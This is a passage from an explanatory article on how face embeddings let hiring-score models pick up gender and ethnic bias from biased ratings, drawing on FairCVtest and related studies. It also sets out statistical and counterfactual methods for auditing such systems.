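Deleting the gender or ethnicity field replaces a recorded 0 or 1 with a probability. If the face makes that probability 0.98 for one person and 0.03 for another, very little has changed. Actuaries know this problem from insurance pricing, where leaving the protected attribute out of the model is called "fairness through unawareness". *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) concludes that this still discriminates indirectly. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) points out that an algorithm can build a proxy from a combination of features that each seem innocent. The numbers in a face embedding are a good example of such features.

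Deleting group membership from a model's inputs works only if the remaining inputs carry no information about it. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, measured how much this matters on datasets about income, employment, crime, credit and medicine. They changed favourable training labels of a disadvantaged group to unfavourable and tested the models on unaltered labels. They measured unfairness partly by the difference between groups in the true positive rate, the share of people with a favourable true label whom the model rates favourably.

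In the income data, the other inputs predicted gender with an AUROC of 0.93. Flipping a fifth of the women's favourable labels raised the gap from 0.08 to 0.21, and flipping all of them raised it to 0.55. In the employment data, the other inputs predicted ethnicity much less well (AUROC 0.68), and flipping every favourable label raised the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09, not a significant change. This comparison alone would be weak evidence because the datasets differ in many ways, but Ceccon and colleagues also removed the most gendered inputs from the income data one at a time. The same label bias did less harm as gender became harder to predict.

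### When the leakage stays unused

If d is 0, the derivation gives score = M, so the face does not affect the score, however well a probe can read gender from it. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) gives the general condition that the outcome must be independent of the attribute, given the other inputs. Even when Peña and colleagues gave a network the gender field along with unbiased scores, its scores for men and women did not differ.

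Their data was balanced, and the ratings depended only on the merits, plus a little random noise. Real application forms record merits less precisely. If "education: 0.8" covers both strong and weak degrees, and the women with that code have a strong one more often than the men do, then gender helps to predict even a fair rating. Balanced data prevents this only if the groups are also alike in whatever the form doesn't record.

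High accuracy from a probe that predicts gender or ethnicity from face embeddings is a reason to examine the ratings, but it doesn't prove that the scores are biased. Showing that the ratings are fair is harder, because it requires a better measure of merit than the ratings themselves.

### Bias without biased ratings

#### Merits that the form does not record

Suppose the hotel chain's raters fairly reward calmness with difficult guests, the application form doesn't cover it, and women are calmer on average. The equations are the same as before, with a bonus in place of the penalty. The model raises the score of everyone with a woman's face, including women who are not calm. No one can tell from the ratings and inputs alone whether the adjustment reflects the raters' prejudice or a real difference that the form missed.

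Even before Isley and colleagues added any bias to the admission scores, their model rated the male-presenting version of an application 0.64 points lower (with a margin of 0.56). Models with a broader set of inputs, including information on past student performance, showed almost no such difference, which suggests that gender had been standing in for the missing information. Isley and colleagues offer the same explanation for a well-known failure at Amazon, where an internal hiring algorithm marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Missing job-related inputs could have had this effect, as could the biased hiring data that most people blame.

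#### Groups that differ in measured merit

If men and women differ in merit, merit gives some information about gender. The gap in scores is then the real gap in merit plus d·R², where d is the penalty and R² is now the share of the variance in gender that merit and the face explain together. With a merit gap of half a standard deviation, merit alone explains about 6% of that variance, so about 6% of the penalty reaches the scores even without a picture.

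If the groups had a real gap of that size and the ratings were unbiased, the selection rates would also be 26.8% and 13.2%, as in the last row of the table. The four-fifths test compares only selection rates, so failing it doesn't prove that the ratings were biased.

Biased ratings can also distort the weights a model gives to legitimate merits. Isley and colleagues simulated raters who favoured economics, business and engineering majors, most of whom were men. Even models that used only criteria developed with admissions staff learned this preference, because those criteria included the applicant's major. The quality of the admitted class fell as the preference grew.

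#### Merits measured less accurately for one group

A test may measure merit well in men but badly in women, for example because its makers tried it out mostly on men. Suppose true merit has the same distribution in both groups and the ratings are fair, but true merit accounts for 90% of the variance in men's measured merit and only 50% of the variance in women's.

A model without the face must rank people by measured merit. Women's measured merit contains more error, so it is more spread out and more women land at the top by luck. The top 20% includes 23.4% of women and 16.6% of men. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) describes how a selector who ignores group membership can underrepresent the group with the more precise estimates.

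If the model also has a face that fully reveals gender, the rates swap exactly, to 23.4% of men and 16.6% of women. A woman's high result is more likely to be an error than a man's, so the model now moves it further towards the average, and fewer women get very high scores. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.71, even though there is no prejudice in the data. Economists have discussed a related mechanism since Phelps's work on statistical discrimination. As Chambers and Echenique (2018) explain it, workers may be worth more to a firm when it has a more precise signal about them, because it can match them to suitable tasks.

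#### Too few examples of a group

A shortage of biased examples can reduce how much bias a model learns, even though a lack of training examples is often blamed for biased models. Suppose women are only 10% of past candidates and a readout identifies gender correctly 90% of the time. A candidate it marks as a woman is then just as likely to be a man, so the ideal model makes a smaller deduction. It passes on 39% of the penalty, compared with 64% when half the candidates are women. A real model trained on few examples can pass on much more or much less than the ideal model, because it also fits chance patterns in the data.

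When Ceccon and colleagues removed the disadvantaged group from the training data completely, the gap in true positive rates hardly changed in most of their tests. But it grew for gender in the income data, from 0.08 to 0.21, and in a set of chest X-rays, from 0.01 to 0.06. After they flipped a fifth of the group's favourable labels, the gap was smaller in six of eight tests when the group was left out than when it was included, but the difference was usually less than the variation between repeated runs. A vendor who adds more women to the training data, with ratings from the same biased raters, may therefore not have improved anything, though these results don't justify training on men alone.

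#### Text and voice

Even without the face, other inputs can still reveal gender. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) predicted gender from applicants' structured data and short biographies with names, pronouns and titles removed. Their accuracy was 74.5% to 80.2%, depending on the text embedding. By the formula above, these inputs would pass on at least 24% to 36% of a penalty to the score.

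Two proxies together also pass on more of the penalty than either does alone. If the face and the text each predict the group with 75% accuracy and their errors are independent, they agree 62.5% of the time and are then right in 90% of cases. When they disagree, they cancel out. Together they pass on 40% of the penalty, and dropping the picture would reduce this to 25%. Dropping it might help much less in a video interview, because voice alone separated men from women almost perfectly in the interviews that Booth and colleagues studied.

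## Experiments with synthetic job applications

In real hiring data nobody knows what an applicant would have scored with unbiased raters, so it is hard to tell how much of a gap between groups is bias. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the applicants. They give everyone a fair score, take points off one group, train a scoring model on the result, and check how many points the model takes off applicants who were not in the training data. Peña and colleagues built a test of this kind for faces, FairCVtest, using a dataset of invented applicants, FairCVdb. The 2020 and 2023 versions use different merits, inputs and cut-offs, so their figures are not interchangeable.

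### How the 2020 experiment worked

Peña and colleagues generated 24,000 profiles with 12 merits each: education, availability, previous experience, whether there was a recommendation letter, and proficiency in each of eight languages. Education levels followed US census figures for the whole population, regardless of a profile's gender or ethnicity. The unbiased score was a weighted sum of the merits plus a little random noise. A recruitment expert advised on the weights.

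Every profile also had a gender, an ethnic group and a photograph of a real person who matched both. The photographs came from DiveFace, which has images of 24,000 people, with equal numbers of Black, Asian and Caucasian men and women.

Peña and colleagues created biased labels by changing the scores according to group. In the gender version, they lowered women's scores. In the ethnicity version, they lowered one group's scores, raised another's by the same amount, and left the third's unchanged. They do not report the size of the penalty.

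The scoring model was a neural network with two hidden layers of ten units each. When it used the face, its inputs were the 12 merits and the 20 numbers left after compressing the recognition network's output, which gave it only about 450 parameters. Peña and colleagues trained it on 19,200 profiles and tested it on the other 4,800. Both sets had nearly equal numbers of profiles from every group.

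The researchers trained several versions of the scoring model with different inputs and labels, and for each version selected the 100 test profiles with the highest scores, about 2% of the pool. The gender and ethnicity columns below come from separate models, trained on gender-biased and ethnicity-biased scores respectively.

| Training scores | Inputs besides merits | Men | Women | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
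|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Gender and ethnicity fields | 51% | 49% | 33% | 34% | 33% |
| Biased | Gender and ethnicity fields | 87% | 13% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Biased | None | 50% | 50% | 32% | 34% | 34% |
| Biased | Face embedding | 77% | 23% | 53% | 31% | 16% |
| Biased | Face embedding after a removal method | 50% | 50% | 35% | 30% | 35% |

### What the face added

When trained on biased scores with only the merits as input, the model picked as many women as men, because the merits were unrelated to gender. Adding the face, without a gender or ethnicity field, raised the men's share of those picked to 77%. Since the two groups are the same size, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates was 23/77, or 0.30. With the gender field, it was 0.15.

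Peña and colleagues give a single figure for each version of the model, and 100 people is a small sample. The 95% margin of error around 77% is about 8 points either way. Even the low end of that range is far from 50%, but a difference of a few points between two rows of the table could be due to chance.

They also compared the full score distributions of men and women using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. It was 0.452 with the gender field, 0.171 with the face, and close to zero with merits alone. For two bell curves of equal width, the divergence is half the squared distance between their averages, measured in standard deviations. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, the gap between men's and women's averages was about 0.95 standard deviations with the gender field and 0.58 with the face, so the face reproduced about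 60% of the gap. The ratio of the two divergences is only 38% because the divergence grows with the square of the gap. Estimating the gap from the top 100 in a similar way gives about 65%.

By the formulas derived earlier for a two-valued readout, a face that reveals gender with an accuracy between 81% and 89% would have this effect. Öztürk and colleagues identified gender with 95.8% accuracy from a 512-number embedding. The compression to 20 numbers may have removed some information about gender, in which case a vendor who uses the full embedding would pass on more of the bias than this experiment did.

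The results for ethnicity were similar, but the face had less effect relative to the explicit field. The same kind of calculation suggests that it reproduced only about 30% of the gap between Groups 1 and 3. This figure is rough because it depends on the single member of Group 3 who reached the top 100 when the model was given the ethnicity field. The compressed embedding may reveal ethnicity less clearly than gender, but Peña and colleagues didn't run a probe on it. They refer to the groups only by number. *Exploring Fusion Techniques in Multimodal AI-Based Recruitment* (Swati, Roy and Ntoutsi, 2024) reran the 2023 version of the testbed and found that the model given only faces favoured Caucasian applicants and marked down Black ones. Group 1 is therefore probably Caucasian and Group 3 Black.

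The validation errors in the 2020 study support the earlier point about accuracy measured against past ratings. Among the models trained on gender-biased scores, the one given the gender field had the lowest error, followed by the one given the face and then the one given only merits. Their ranking by fairness was the reverse.

### The 2023 version

For the 2023 version, Peña and colleagues gave each profile a name, an occupation and a short biography that a real person had published online. The ten occupations fall into four sectors, such as health care and education, and each sector has a value for how well it suits the job. The score now depends on that value and seven merits, because only three languages remain. The scoring model is somewhat larger, with hidden layers of 40 and 20 units.

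All three versions of the model received merits, a face embedding and a biography. The first was trained on unbiased scores and served as a control that the 2020 study lacked, since it had access to the face but no bias to learn. The second was trained on biased scores. The third was also trained on biased scores, but its face embeddings had been processed with SensitiveNets, a method for removing sensitive information, and its biographies had been stripped of pronouns and other explicit signs of gender. Peña and colleagues then picked the top 1,000 of the 4,800 test profiles.

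| Model | Men | Women | Selection ratio, gender | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Lowest selection ratio, ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased scores | 51.9% | 48.1% | 0.93 | 34.2% | 35.0% | 30.8% | 0.88 |
| Biased scores | 72.9% | 27.1% | 0.37 | 50.8% | 30.4% | 18.8% | 0.37 |
| Biased scores, after removal | 52.8% | 47.2% | 0.89 | 36.7% | 32.7% | 30.6% | 0.83 |

In the control with unbiased labels, the model selected nearly equal shares of every group, as the theory predicts, even though both the face and the biography revealed gender.

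The score distributions of men and women were further apart than with the 2020 face model, with a divergence of 0.320 instead of 0.171. The selection ratio for gender was still closer to parity, at 0.37 instead of 0.30, because the employer in this simulation takes the top 21% instead of the top 2%.

#### What the hidden layer contained

Peña and colleagues also trained probes on the output of the scoring model's first hidden layer, where the network has already combined the face, the biography and the merits. Their best probe identified gender correctly 89.5% of the time after training on biased scores. After training on unbiased scores it managed 65.0%, even though the model had exactly the same inputs. For the three ethnic groups, where chance is 33%, the figures were 76.4% and 54.1%. (The 54.1% may be a copying error. It and the figure for a second classifier match, to two decimal places,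 the gender results after removal.)

The labels strongly influenced how much gender information the network kept. When the scores were biased, gender helped predict them, and the hidden layer came to represent it clearly. Gender did not help predict unbiased scores. The network still kept some gender information in that case, but the selection was balanced.

Peña, Fierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in LLMs*, saw the same shift in a later experiment on the biographies. In a two-dimensional projection of the hidden layer, applicants clustered by occupational sector after unbiased training, but after biased training those clusters mostly disappeared and the applicants fell into two regions that matched gender.

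### How much of the 2023 gap comes from the face

In the 2020 study, the face was the only difference between a model that picked 50% men and one that picked 77%, so the face must have caused the change. The 2023 study doesn't isolate the face in this way, because every version has both a face and a biography, and the version after removal changes both at once. The original biographies contain words like "she" and "Ms.", so the model could have learned the whole gender bias from the text alone.

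Later experiments without faces show that text alone can leak gender into scores. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues trained scoring models on only merits and biographies, using the language models BERT and RoBERTa to encode the text. The divergence between men's and women's scores was 0.310 with BERT and 0.339 with RoBERTa, about the same as the 0.320 from face and text together. Men made up 69.4% and 67.0% of the top 500, respectively. Petkova (2025), in *Gender and Ethnicity Bias Mitigation in Automatic Recruitment*, also used biographies without faces and found 23% women in the top 100, the same share as in the 2020 experiment with faces. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tried nine ways of encoding the original biographies and could predict gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy. Their scoring models had selection ratios between 0.24 and 0.33 in the top 100.

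This does not rule out that the face played a part in 2023. When two inputs both reveal gender, a network can use either or both and produce much the same final scores. Separating their effects would require training the model with each input alone and then with both.

Swati and colleagues trained separate models on the merits, the biographies and the faces, as well as models that combined all three. The face-only model was the most biased for both gender and ethnicity. When the labels were unbiased, it gave nearly everyone a score between 0.39 and 0.44, close to the average. That makes sense, because the faces in this dataset have no connection to merit. They can help a model predict the labels only by revealing group membership, and only when the labels are biased. Because the face-only model has nothing else to use, we can't infer from its bias how much weight a combined model gives the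 face.

The 2023 results are much easier to interpret for ethnicity than for gender. Peña and colleagues matched biographies to profiles by gender only, so any hint of ethnicity in a biography is unrelated to the ethnic group in the profile. Accordingly, Swati and colleagues found no ethnic bias in their text-only model, and their merits-only model gave closely aligned scores across groups. The face is by far the most likely source of the ethnic gap, in which Group 3 was selected at 37% of the rate of Group 1. This figure is therefore better evidence about faces than the almost identical one for gender.

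Swati and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the inputs. Early fusion puts them all into one model, as FairCVtest does, while late fusion trains a model for each input and combines the scores. They concluded that early fusion was more accurate and fairer. The accuracy result seems sound, but the fairness claim is doubtful when the labels are biased. Their early-fusion model closely matched the training scores, so it would also reproduce any bias in them.

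### Qualified candidates lost to the bias

Because the unbiased scores are known, researchers can also count how many of the best candidates a biased model misses. Peña, Fierrez and colleagues did this with their biography models. The BERT version found 78.2% of the candidates who belonged in the top 500 when it was trained on unbiased scores, and 71.2% when it was trained on biased ones. The share of qualified men it found rose from 76.8% to 87.6%, while the share of qualified women fell from 79.6% to 54.8%.

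The imbalance was greater in the stricter selection that Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys tested. Depending on how they encoded the original biographies, their models found 90% to 98% of the men who belonged in the top 100, but only 35% to 47% of the women.

No one has published these figures for the face model of 2020. Its bias was about as large as Petkova's, so the losses would probably be similar in size. An employer might not notice them, because the qualified women who are screened out never get an interview that would reveal the mistake.

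### Results after removing gender and ethnicity

The 2020 study is the cleaner test of removing gender and ethnicity information from face embeddings, because only the embedding changed. After Peña and colleagues applied SensitiveNets, the top 100 candidates went from 77 men and 23 women to 50 of each. The shares of the three ethnic groups went from 53%, 31% and 16% to 35%, 30% and 35%. Divergences fell to about the level of the models trained on unbiased scores. The scoring model was still trained on biased labels, but the embedding could no longer be used to identify the candidates to whom the penalty applied.

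In the 2023 experiment, the gender gap also nearly disappeared, and the best probe's accuracy at predicting gender from the hidden layer fell to 54.1%. Removing gender information from the face embeddings can't fully explain these drops, because the biographies no longer contained explicit gender words either.

Ethnicity was harder to remove. The average divergence between groups fell from 0.178 to 0.061, still well above the control's 0.023, and a probe could still identify the ethnic group 48.9% of the time. It seems more likely that SensitiveNets left some ethnicity information in the face embedding, a concern also raised by later tests of the method, than that the merits act as a weak proxy for ethnicity, as Peña and colleagues suggest. Their explanation is doubtful because the model with merits alone selected the three groups almost equally in 2020, and the merits-only model of Swati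 and colleagues, which used the 2023 profiles, also showed little difference between groups.

Several groups have instead tried removing gender from the biographies. Their results matter for systems that use face images, because removing gender from the photograph achieves little if the text still reveals it.

- Petkova deleted or replaced explicit gender words, then translated each biography into French and back to get rid of stylistic clues. The share of women in the top 100 rose from 23% to 44%. The same treatment did not significantly reduce ethnic bias, as one would expect when the biographies have no link to the profile's ethnic group.
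- Peña, Fierrez and colleagues masked names and the gendered words that their models relied on, which brought the selection ratio in the top 500 from 0.44 to 0.97 with BERT. When they instead trained the network to hide gender in its hidden layer, the ratio was 0.85.
- Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used biographies without explicit gender words and tuned their models partly for fairness. The ratios ranged from 0.67 to 0.92, and seven of the nine models were below 0.8. Many of these shortfalls are too small to mean much. A ratio of 0.72, the most common result, corresponds to 42 women in the top 100, which could easily happen by chance.

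One of the BERT results also suggests caution about small differences. The model that learned to hide gender found 83.0% of the candidates who belonged in the top 500, while the model trained on unbiased scores found 78.2%. Removing gender bias cannot explain this gap, because the second model had none to remove. The extra training objective may have helped in some other way, or results may vary by several points between training runs.

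### What invented applicants leave out

FairCVtest shows convincingly that a small scoring model can learn a bias through an embedding from a network trained only to recognise people. It is much less certain how large the effect would be in a real company.

The injected penalty is large compared with the gender gap in the public set of interview videos mentioned earlier, where the correlation of 0.069 between gender and ratings corresponds to about 0.14 standard deviations. If the gap with the gender field was about 0.95 standard deviations, it was roughly seven times as large. If 60% of a 0.14 penalty leaked through the face, the selection ratio in the top 2% would be about 0.8 instead of 0.3. Other raters may well be more biased than the people who rated those videos, but the figure of 77% men results from one chosen penalty and is not an estimate of what face-based hiring software does.

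The scores also contain very little noise, and there are 19,200 rated applicants to learn from, compared with 511 students in the interviews that Booth and colleagues collected. With fewer and noisier ratings, it would be harder for a model to distinguish a group penalty from coincidence. The groups here are also equal in size. An ideal model would pass on less of the penalty if the penalised group were small, as the earlier calculation showed.

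The model given only merits selected exactly 50% women despite the biased labels because the synthetic merits were independent of gender and ethnicity. Real merits seldom are. Career breaks, job titles and choice of degree all differ between men and women, so an employer who drops the photograph should expect some improvement, but not an exactly equal split.

Finally, the invented applicants never did a job. Their "unbiased score" comes from a formula that Peña and colleagues wrote, which doesn't include the face. The experiments therefore can't show whether a real face or expression would help to predict job performance.

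Newer datasets fix some of these problems. *Synthetic CVs To Build and Test Fairness-Aware Hiring Tools* (Saldivar, Gatzioura and Castillo, 2025) describes 1,730 artificial CVs modelled on 1,211 real ones, which people in Europe had donated along with information about their age, gender, religion, origin and disabilities. The work histories should therefore be more realistic than random merits. But the dataset leaves out photographs, so it can't be used to study faces.

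Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, object to datasets in which researchers add demographic details by hand, because this can break the real relationships between attributes. They built 60,800 résumés for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education and experience vary with gender, race and age roughly as they do among actual workers. This lets them separate score differences due to qualifications from those due to names and addresses, which FairCVtest cannot do because its groups have the same qualifications. One résumé format includes an artificial profile photo. Yu and colleagues give the résumés to existing general language and vision-language models, so their experiment measures bias already present in those models, while FairCVtest measures how a new scoring model learns bias from past ratings.

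## Auditing a scoring system that takes the face as input

To find out what information a scoring model uses, an auditor has to compare the scores of similar candidates, or change the face and check whether the score changes. Peña and colleagues had unbiased scores for their synthetic applications to compare with, but an auditor of a real hiring system does not. A probe can detect information about gender in the embeddings, but a scoring model can leave that information unused, and the model that Peña and colleagues trained on unbiased scores largely did.

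Most of the tests below require each candidate's gender and ethnicity. If the employer never recorded them, the auditor has to ask the candidates or get observers to label the pictures. Wrong labels make any gap between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and 5% of the labels in each are wrong, the gap in average scores looks 10% smaller than it is.

### Comparing candidates with the same merits

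The cheapest test needs only a table with every candidate's merits, group and score. A regression estimates the gap between groups at equal merits:

score = a + b₁m₁ + … + b₇m₇ + g·G

G is 1 for women and 0 for men, so g is the average difference between a woman's score and the score of a man with the same merits. This is better evidence than a gap in the raw averages because it is closer to what Booth and colleagues call measurement bias, in which people with the same true scores systematically receive different scores.

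The auditor needs a measure of that true score, and the past ratings can't serve as one if they are biased. Suppose raters took 0.1 off every woman, and the model fully reproduces this penalty. If the raters gave a man and a woman 0.6 each, the model gives them the same score and looks fair, although the woman's merit is 0.7. A model that uses only the merits would score the man at 0.55 and the woman at 0.65, so it would fail the same test by appearing to favour women.

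Even with well-measured merits, a gap doesn't prove that the face is responsible, since it could come from the text, the voice or a skill that the form doesn't record. An audit can also miss bias. If raters overvalued a merit such as a degree subject that mostly men choose, the model may give it too much weight, and comparing people with the same degree would hide this.

Yu and colleagues' method solves part of the problem by separating the influence of qualifications from that of names and addresses. The remaining influence is the direct effect, which is the average change in the score when the group changes and everything else stays the same. A photograph is neither a qualification nor a name or address, so its influence would appear in the direct effect. A selection ratio reflects only the total effect, so effects with opposite signs can cancel out. The method depends on a judgement about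 which inputs count as qualifications, and Yu and colleagues say that other divisions are plausible.

### Replacing and exchanging embeddings

An auditor who can run the scoring model on chosen inputs can test how the face affects scores. The simplest way is to give every candidate the pool's average face embedding, leave the other inputs unchanged, and rank the candidates again. If the model is a weighted sum, the face now adds the same amount to everyone's score, so any change in the ranking shows what the face had contributed. The auditor then counts how many of the selected candidates lose their places and compares each group's selection rate before and after.

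This test has some weaknesses:

- The average of many embeddings is not the embedding of an average-looking person. Recognition embeddings usually lie on the surface of a sphere, while their average lies inside it, where there are no real faces. A neural network may respond to such an input in odd ways. It is safer to give everyone the same real embedding, repeat this with a few dozen others, and average the results.
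- A changed ranking shows that the face matters, but the reason could be age, glasses or a smile.
- The result doesn't predict what would happen if the vendor dropped the picture and retrained the model, because the new model could get more of its information about gender from the text.

Exchanging embeddings between candidates helps to separate gender from other facial information. The auditor first gives each man's application another man's embedding, and each woman's another woman's, and records how far the scores move. Then the auditor exchanges embeddings between men and women. For a weighted sum, the results should follow a simple pattern:

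mean squared change within a gender = 2σ²

mean squared change across genders = 2σ² + Δ²

Here σ² is the variance of the face's contribution to the score among people of the same gender (assumed equal for men and women), and Δ is the difference between the average contribution for men and for women.

In the earlier example of a 0.5 penalty and a 90% readout, the model subtracted 0.45 from the score of anyone it classified as a woman and 0.05 from everyone else's. If two men exchange embeddings, their scores stay the same in 82% of cases and move by 0.40 in the other 18%. If a man's application gets a random woman's embedding, his score falls by 0.32 on average, which is 64% of the penalty and matches the derivation.

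The 18% is a reason not to read too much into exchanges within a gender. Those changes look unrelated to gender, but they happen because the model misclassifies some men as women. Changes from exchanges across genders may look like effects of gender but come from features that tend to go with it in the pictures, such as hair, make-up or smiling. Exchanging embeddings only between people of similar age, ethnicity and expression reduces this problem. The same procedure works for ethnicity, preferably with exchanges within one gender.

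### Submitting edited pictures

The auditor can also submit an application twice, the second time with the photograph edited so that the candidate appears to have another gender or ethnicity. This method requires no access to the embeddings, tests the whole system from the face detector to the final score, and also works for end-to-end and general multimodal models.

#### Why an edit changes more than one thing

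Image generators learn from photographs in which some traits usually occur together, so changing one trait tends to change others. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) found that when they shortened the hair on synthetic faces, the faces also looked more masculine. They corrected for this mathematically, but still had five people rate every picture for gender, skin colour, age, hair length and other traits, and how fake it looked. After they discarded ambiguous and unrealistic pictures, 5,713 of 8,000 remained.

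Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two gender classifiers that made most of their errors on dark-skinned women in photographs of members of parliament. On matched synthetic faces, skin tone had no consistent effect, but short hair led to more errors on women. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs had short hair, so those photographs could not show whether skin tone or hair length explained the errors. But ethnic differences don't always disappear on matched faces. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) also used synthetic faces and found that three recognition models were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces.

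#### A test with salary recommendations

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. An image editor made ten versions of each, showing a man and a woman from each of five ethnic groups, with instructions to leave clothing, pose, expression and background unchanged. The study then gave general multimodal models a portrait, an occupation and a short biography without signs of gender, and told them to recommend a salary as a hiring manager would. It paired every portrait with each of 50 biographies for its occupation, which produced 24,000 recommendations per model.

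| Model | Occupations with a significant ethnic difference | Occupations with a significant gender difference | p-value for ethnicity, all occupations | p-value for gender, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | below 0.001 | 0.133 |
| GPT-5 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0.055 | 0.349 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0.470 | 0.082 |

The evidence of an ethnic effect is strong for Llama but weak for GPT-5, because one p-value below 0.05 in twelve tests could easily be chance. An auditor should also test each job separately, because differences that change direction from one occupation to another can cancel out when the jobs are pooled. Gemini's salaries differed by ethnicity for cooks, nurses and teachers, but the pooled test found no difference.

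Chen and colleagues also had models choose which of two versions of a person looked richer. The favoured group in a pairing was chosen 88% to 93% of the time on average, depending on the model. This result is much less relevant to hiring, because the researchers told the models to imitate how people judge by appearance, stereotypes included.

The edits were good but not perfect. Pixels changed about six times as much inside the face as outside it, but some edits altered the hair or collar. In 12.1% of the pictures, the expression differed from the usual one for that photograph. When models guessed salaries from the picture alone, the gap in favour of men was about 11% if the new face matched the gender of the person originally photographed and 15% if it didn't, so the mismatch between face and body may have added to the effect. Chen and colleagues repeated the task on a smaller set of pictures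 with a second image editor. For GPT-5, the gender gap went in the same direction with both editors in all six occupations, but for Gemini and Qwen, another model, it did so in only three each.

An auditor should therefore use at least two editors, and people who don't know the purpose of the test should check the pictures for changes in age, expression and attractiveness. Comparing edited pictures only with other edited pictures, as Chen and colleagues did, also helps ensure that traces of the editing aren't mistaken for an effect of gender. Some uncertainty will remain, because "perfectly controlled demographic counterfactuals do not exist" (*Bias at the End of the Score*, 2026).

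### Probing the hidden layer

An auditor with access to the scoring model's internals can record a hidden layer's output for every candidate, train a probe to predict gender from the outputs for some candidates, and test it on the rest. The probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, because the FairCVtest network kept some information about gender even after training on unbiased scores. The best baseline is the same network retrained on ratings that the auditor trusts. If there are none, the auditor can retrain it on ratings shuffled among the candidates, which shows how much gender information the network keeps when gender can't help predict the ratings.

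A high probe reading doesn't prove that the score depends on gender, because later layers may not use the information, and a low reading may only mean that the probe was too simple. To test whether the score depends on gender, the auditor can use a linear probe to find the gender direction in the hidden layer, subtract it, and check whether the scores change.

### Selection ratios and sample size

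Selection ratios need only each candidate's group and the outcome, and some legally required audits rely on them. Suppose 500 people apply, half of them women, and the employer selects 56 men and 44 women. The rates are 22.4% and 17.6%, so the ratio is 0.79, just below the four-fifths threshold. If the employer had selected one more woman and one fewer man, it would have been 0.82. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor divides it by its standard error:

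z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ) = 0.048 / √(0.2 × 0.8 × 2/250) ≈ 1.3

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, p is the overall rate of 20%, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. If men and women had equal chances of selection, a difference at least this large would still occur about 18% of the time. The usual threshold is 5%, or a z of about 2. The auditor can report that the ratio fails the rule of thumb, but that the data establish neither a difference nor equality. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.12, so the system could be strongly biased against women or slightly biased in their favour.

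With 5,000 applicants and the same rates, the ratio is still 0.79 but z is 4.2. Chance would produce such a difference only about twice in 100,000 cases, so the auditor can conclude that the process selects women at a lower rate. The interval for the ratio is now 0.70 to 0.88, which excludes equality, but the long-run ratio could still be above or below 0.8. The result doesn't show the cause. To find out whether the face contributed, the auditor needs to run one of the tests that change the face.

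An auditor with only 500 applicants can detect a gap more easily by using the scores as well as the selection decisions. If the scores are normally distributed, these selection rates correspond to a gap of 0.17 standard deviations. Comparing the two groups' average scores would then give a z of about 1.9 instead of 1.3. Pooling several hiring rounds also helps, as long as the model and the job stay the same.

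The auditor should also compute ratios for combinations of gender and ethnicity, because separate ratios can hide differences between the combined groups. Suppose 250 White men, 250 White women, 250 Black men and 250 Black women apply, and the employer selects 60 White men, 40 White women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. Men and women have the same selection rate, and so do Black and White applicants, so both ratios are 1.00. But White women and Black men are selected at 0.67 times the rate of the other two groups.

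Each split makes the groups smaller and adds comparisons. Two genders and seven ethnic groups make 14 combinations and 91 pairs, and about five of those pairs would show a statistically significant difference by chance alone. A single test of all the groups together is a better first step. In the example with four groups, a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

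### When the vendor supplies only scores

A buyer who has only past scores can compare candidates with the same merits and compute selection ratios, if the merits and groups are on record. A buyer who can also submit applications can run most of the experiments with photographs instead of embeddings, by attaching the same photograph to every application, swapping photographs between candidates, or submitting edited ones. Probing the hidden layer requires the vendor's help.

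Before interpreting any change in score, the buyer should measure how much scores vary when the same application is scored repeatedly. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), which examines hiring models that read CVs, does this with a "null counterfactual", scoring the unchanged originals in several independent runs. If repeated scores for the same application have a standard deviation of 0.03, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.04, so a drop of 0.05 after a single edit could easily be chance. An average drop of 0.05 over 100 edited applications would be clear evidence of an effect, because its standard error is only about 0.004.

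To measure the effect on selection, the same study puts each altered CV back into its original pool and holds everyone else's score fixed. Any change in the candidate's rank then comes from the alteration or from the model's instability, which the repeated runs measure.

### Published tests of products

Few outsiders have published tests of assessment products that use the face. The most informative is a 2021 investigation by Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, of Retorio's software, which produces a personality profile from a video interview. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the journalists made several hundred clips. An actress answered the same interview questions in different outfits, keeping the text and her manner the same, and video producers altered recordings of a diverse group of people. Each comparison changed only one factor.

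Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* lists the main results. The software rated the actress less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. An Asian man scored much higher on conscientiousness and lower on neuroticism in front of a bookshelf or a picture than in front of a plain wall. When the producers darkened the video of a Black woman, the software rated her less agreeable and more neurotic. Changes to the sound had little effect. Retorio replied that "just like in a normal job interview, these factors are taken into account".

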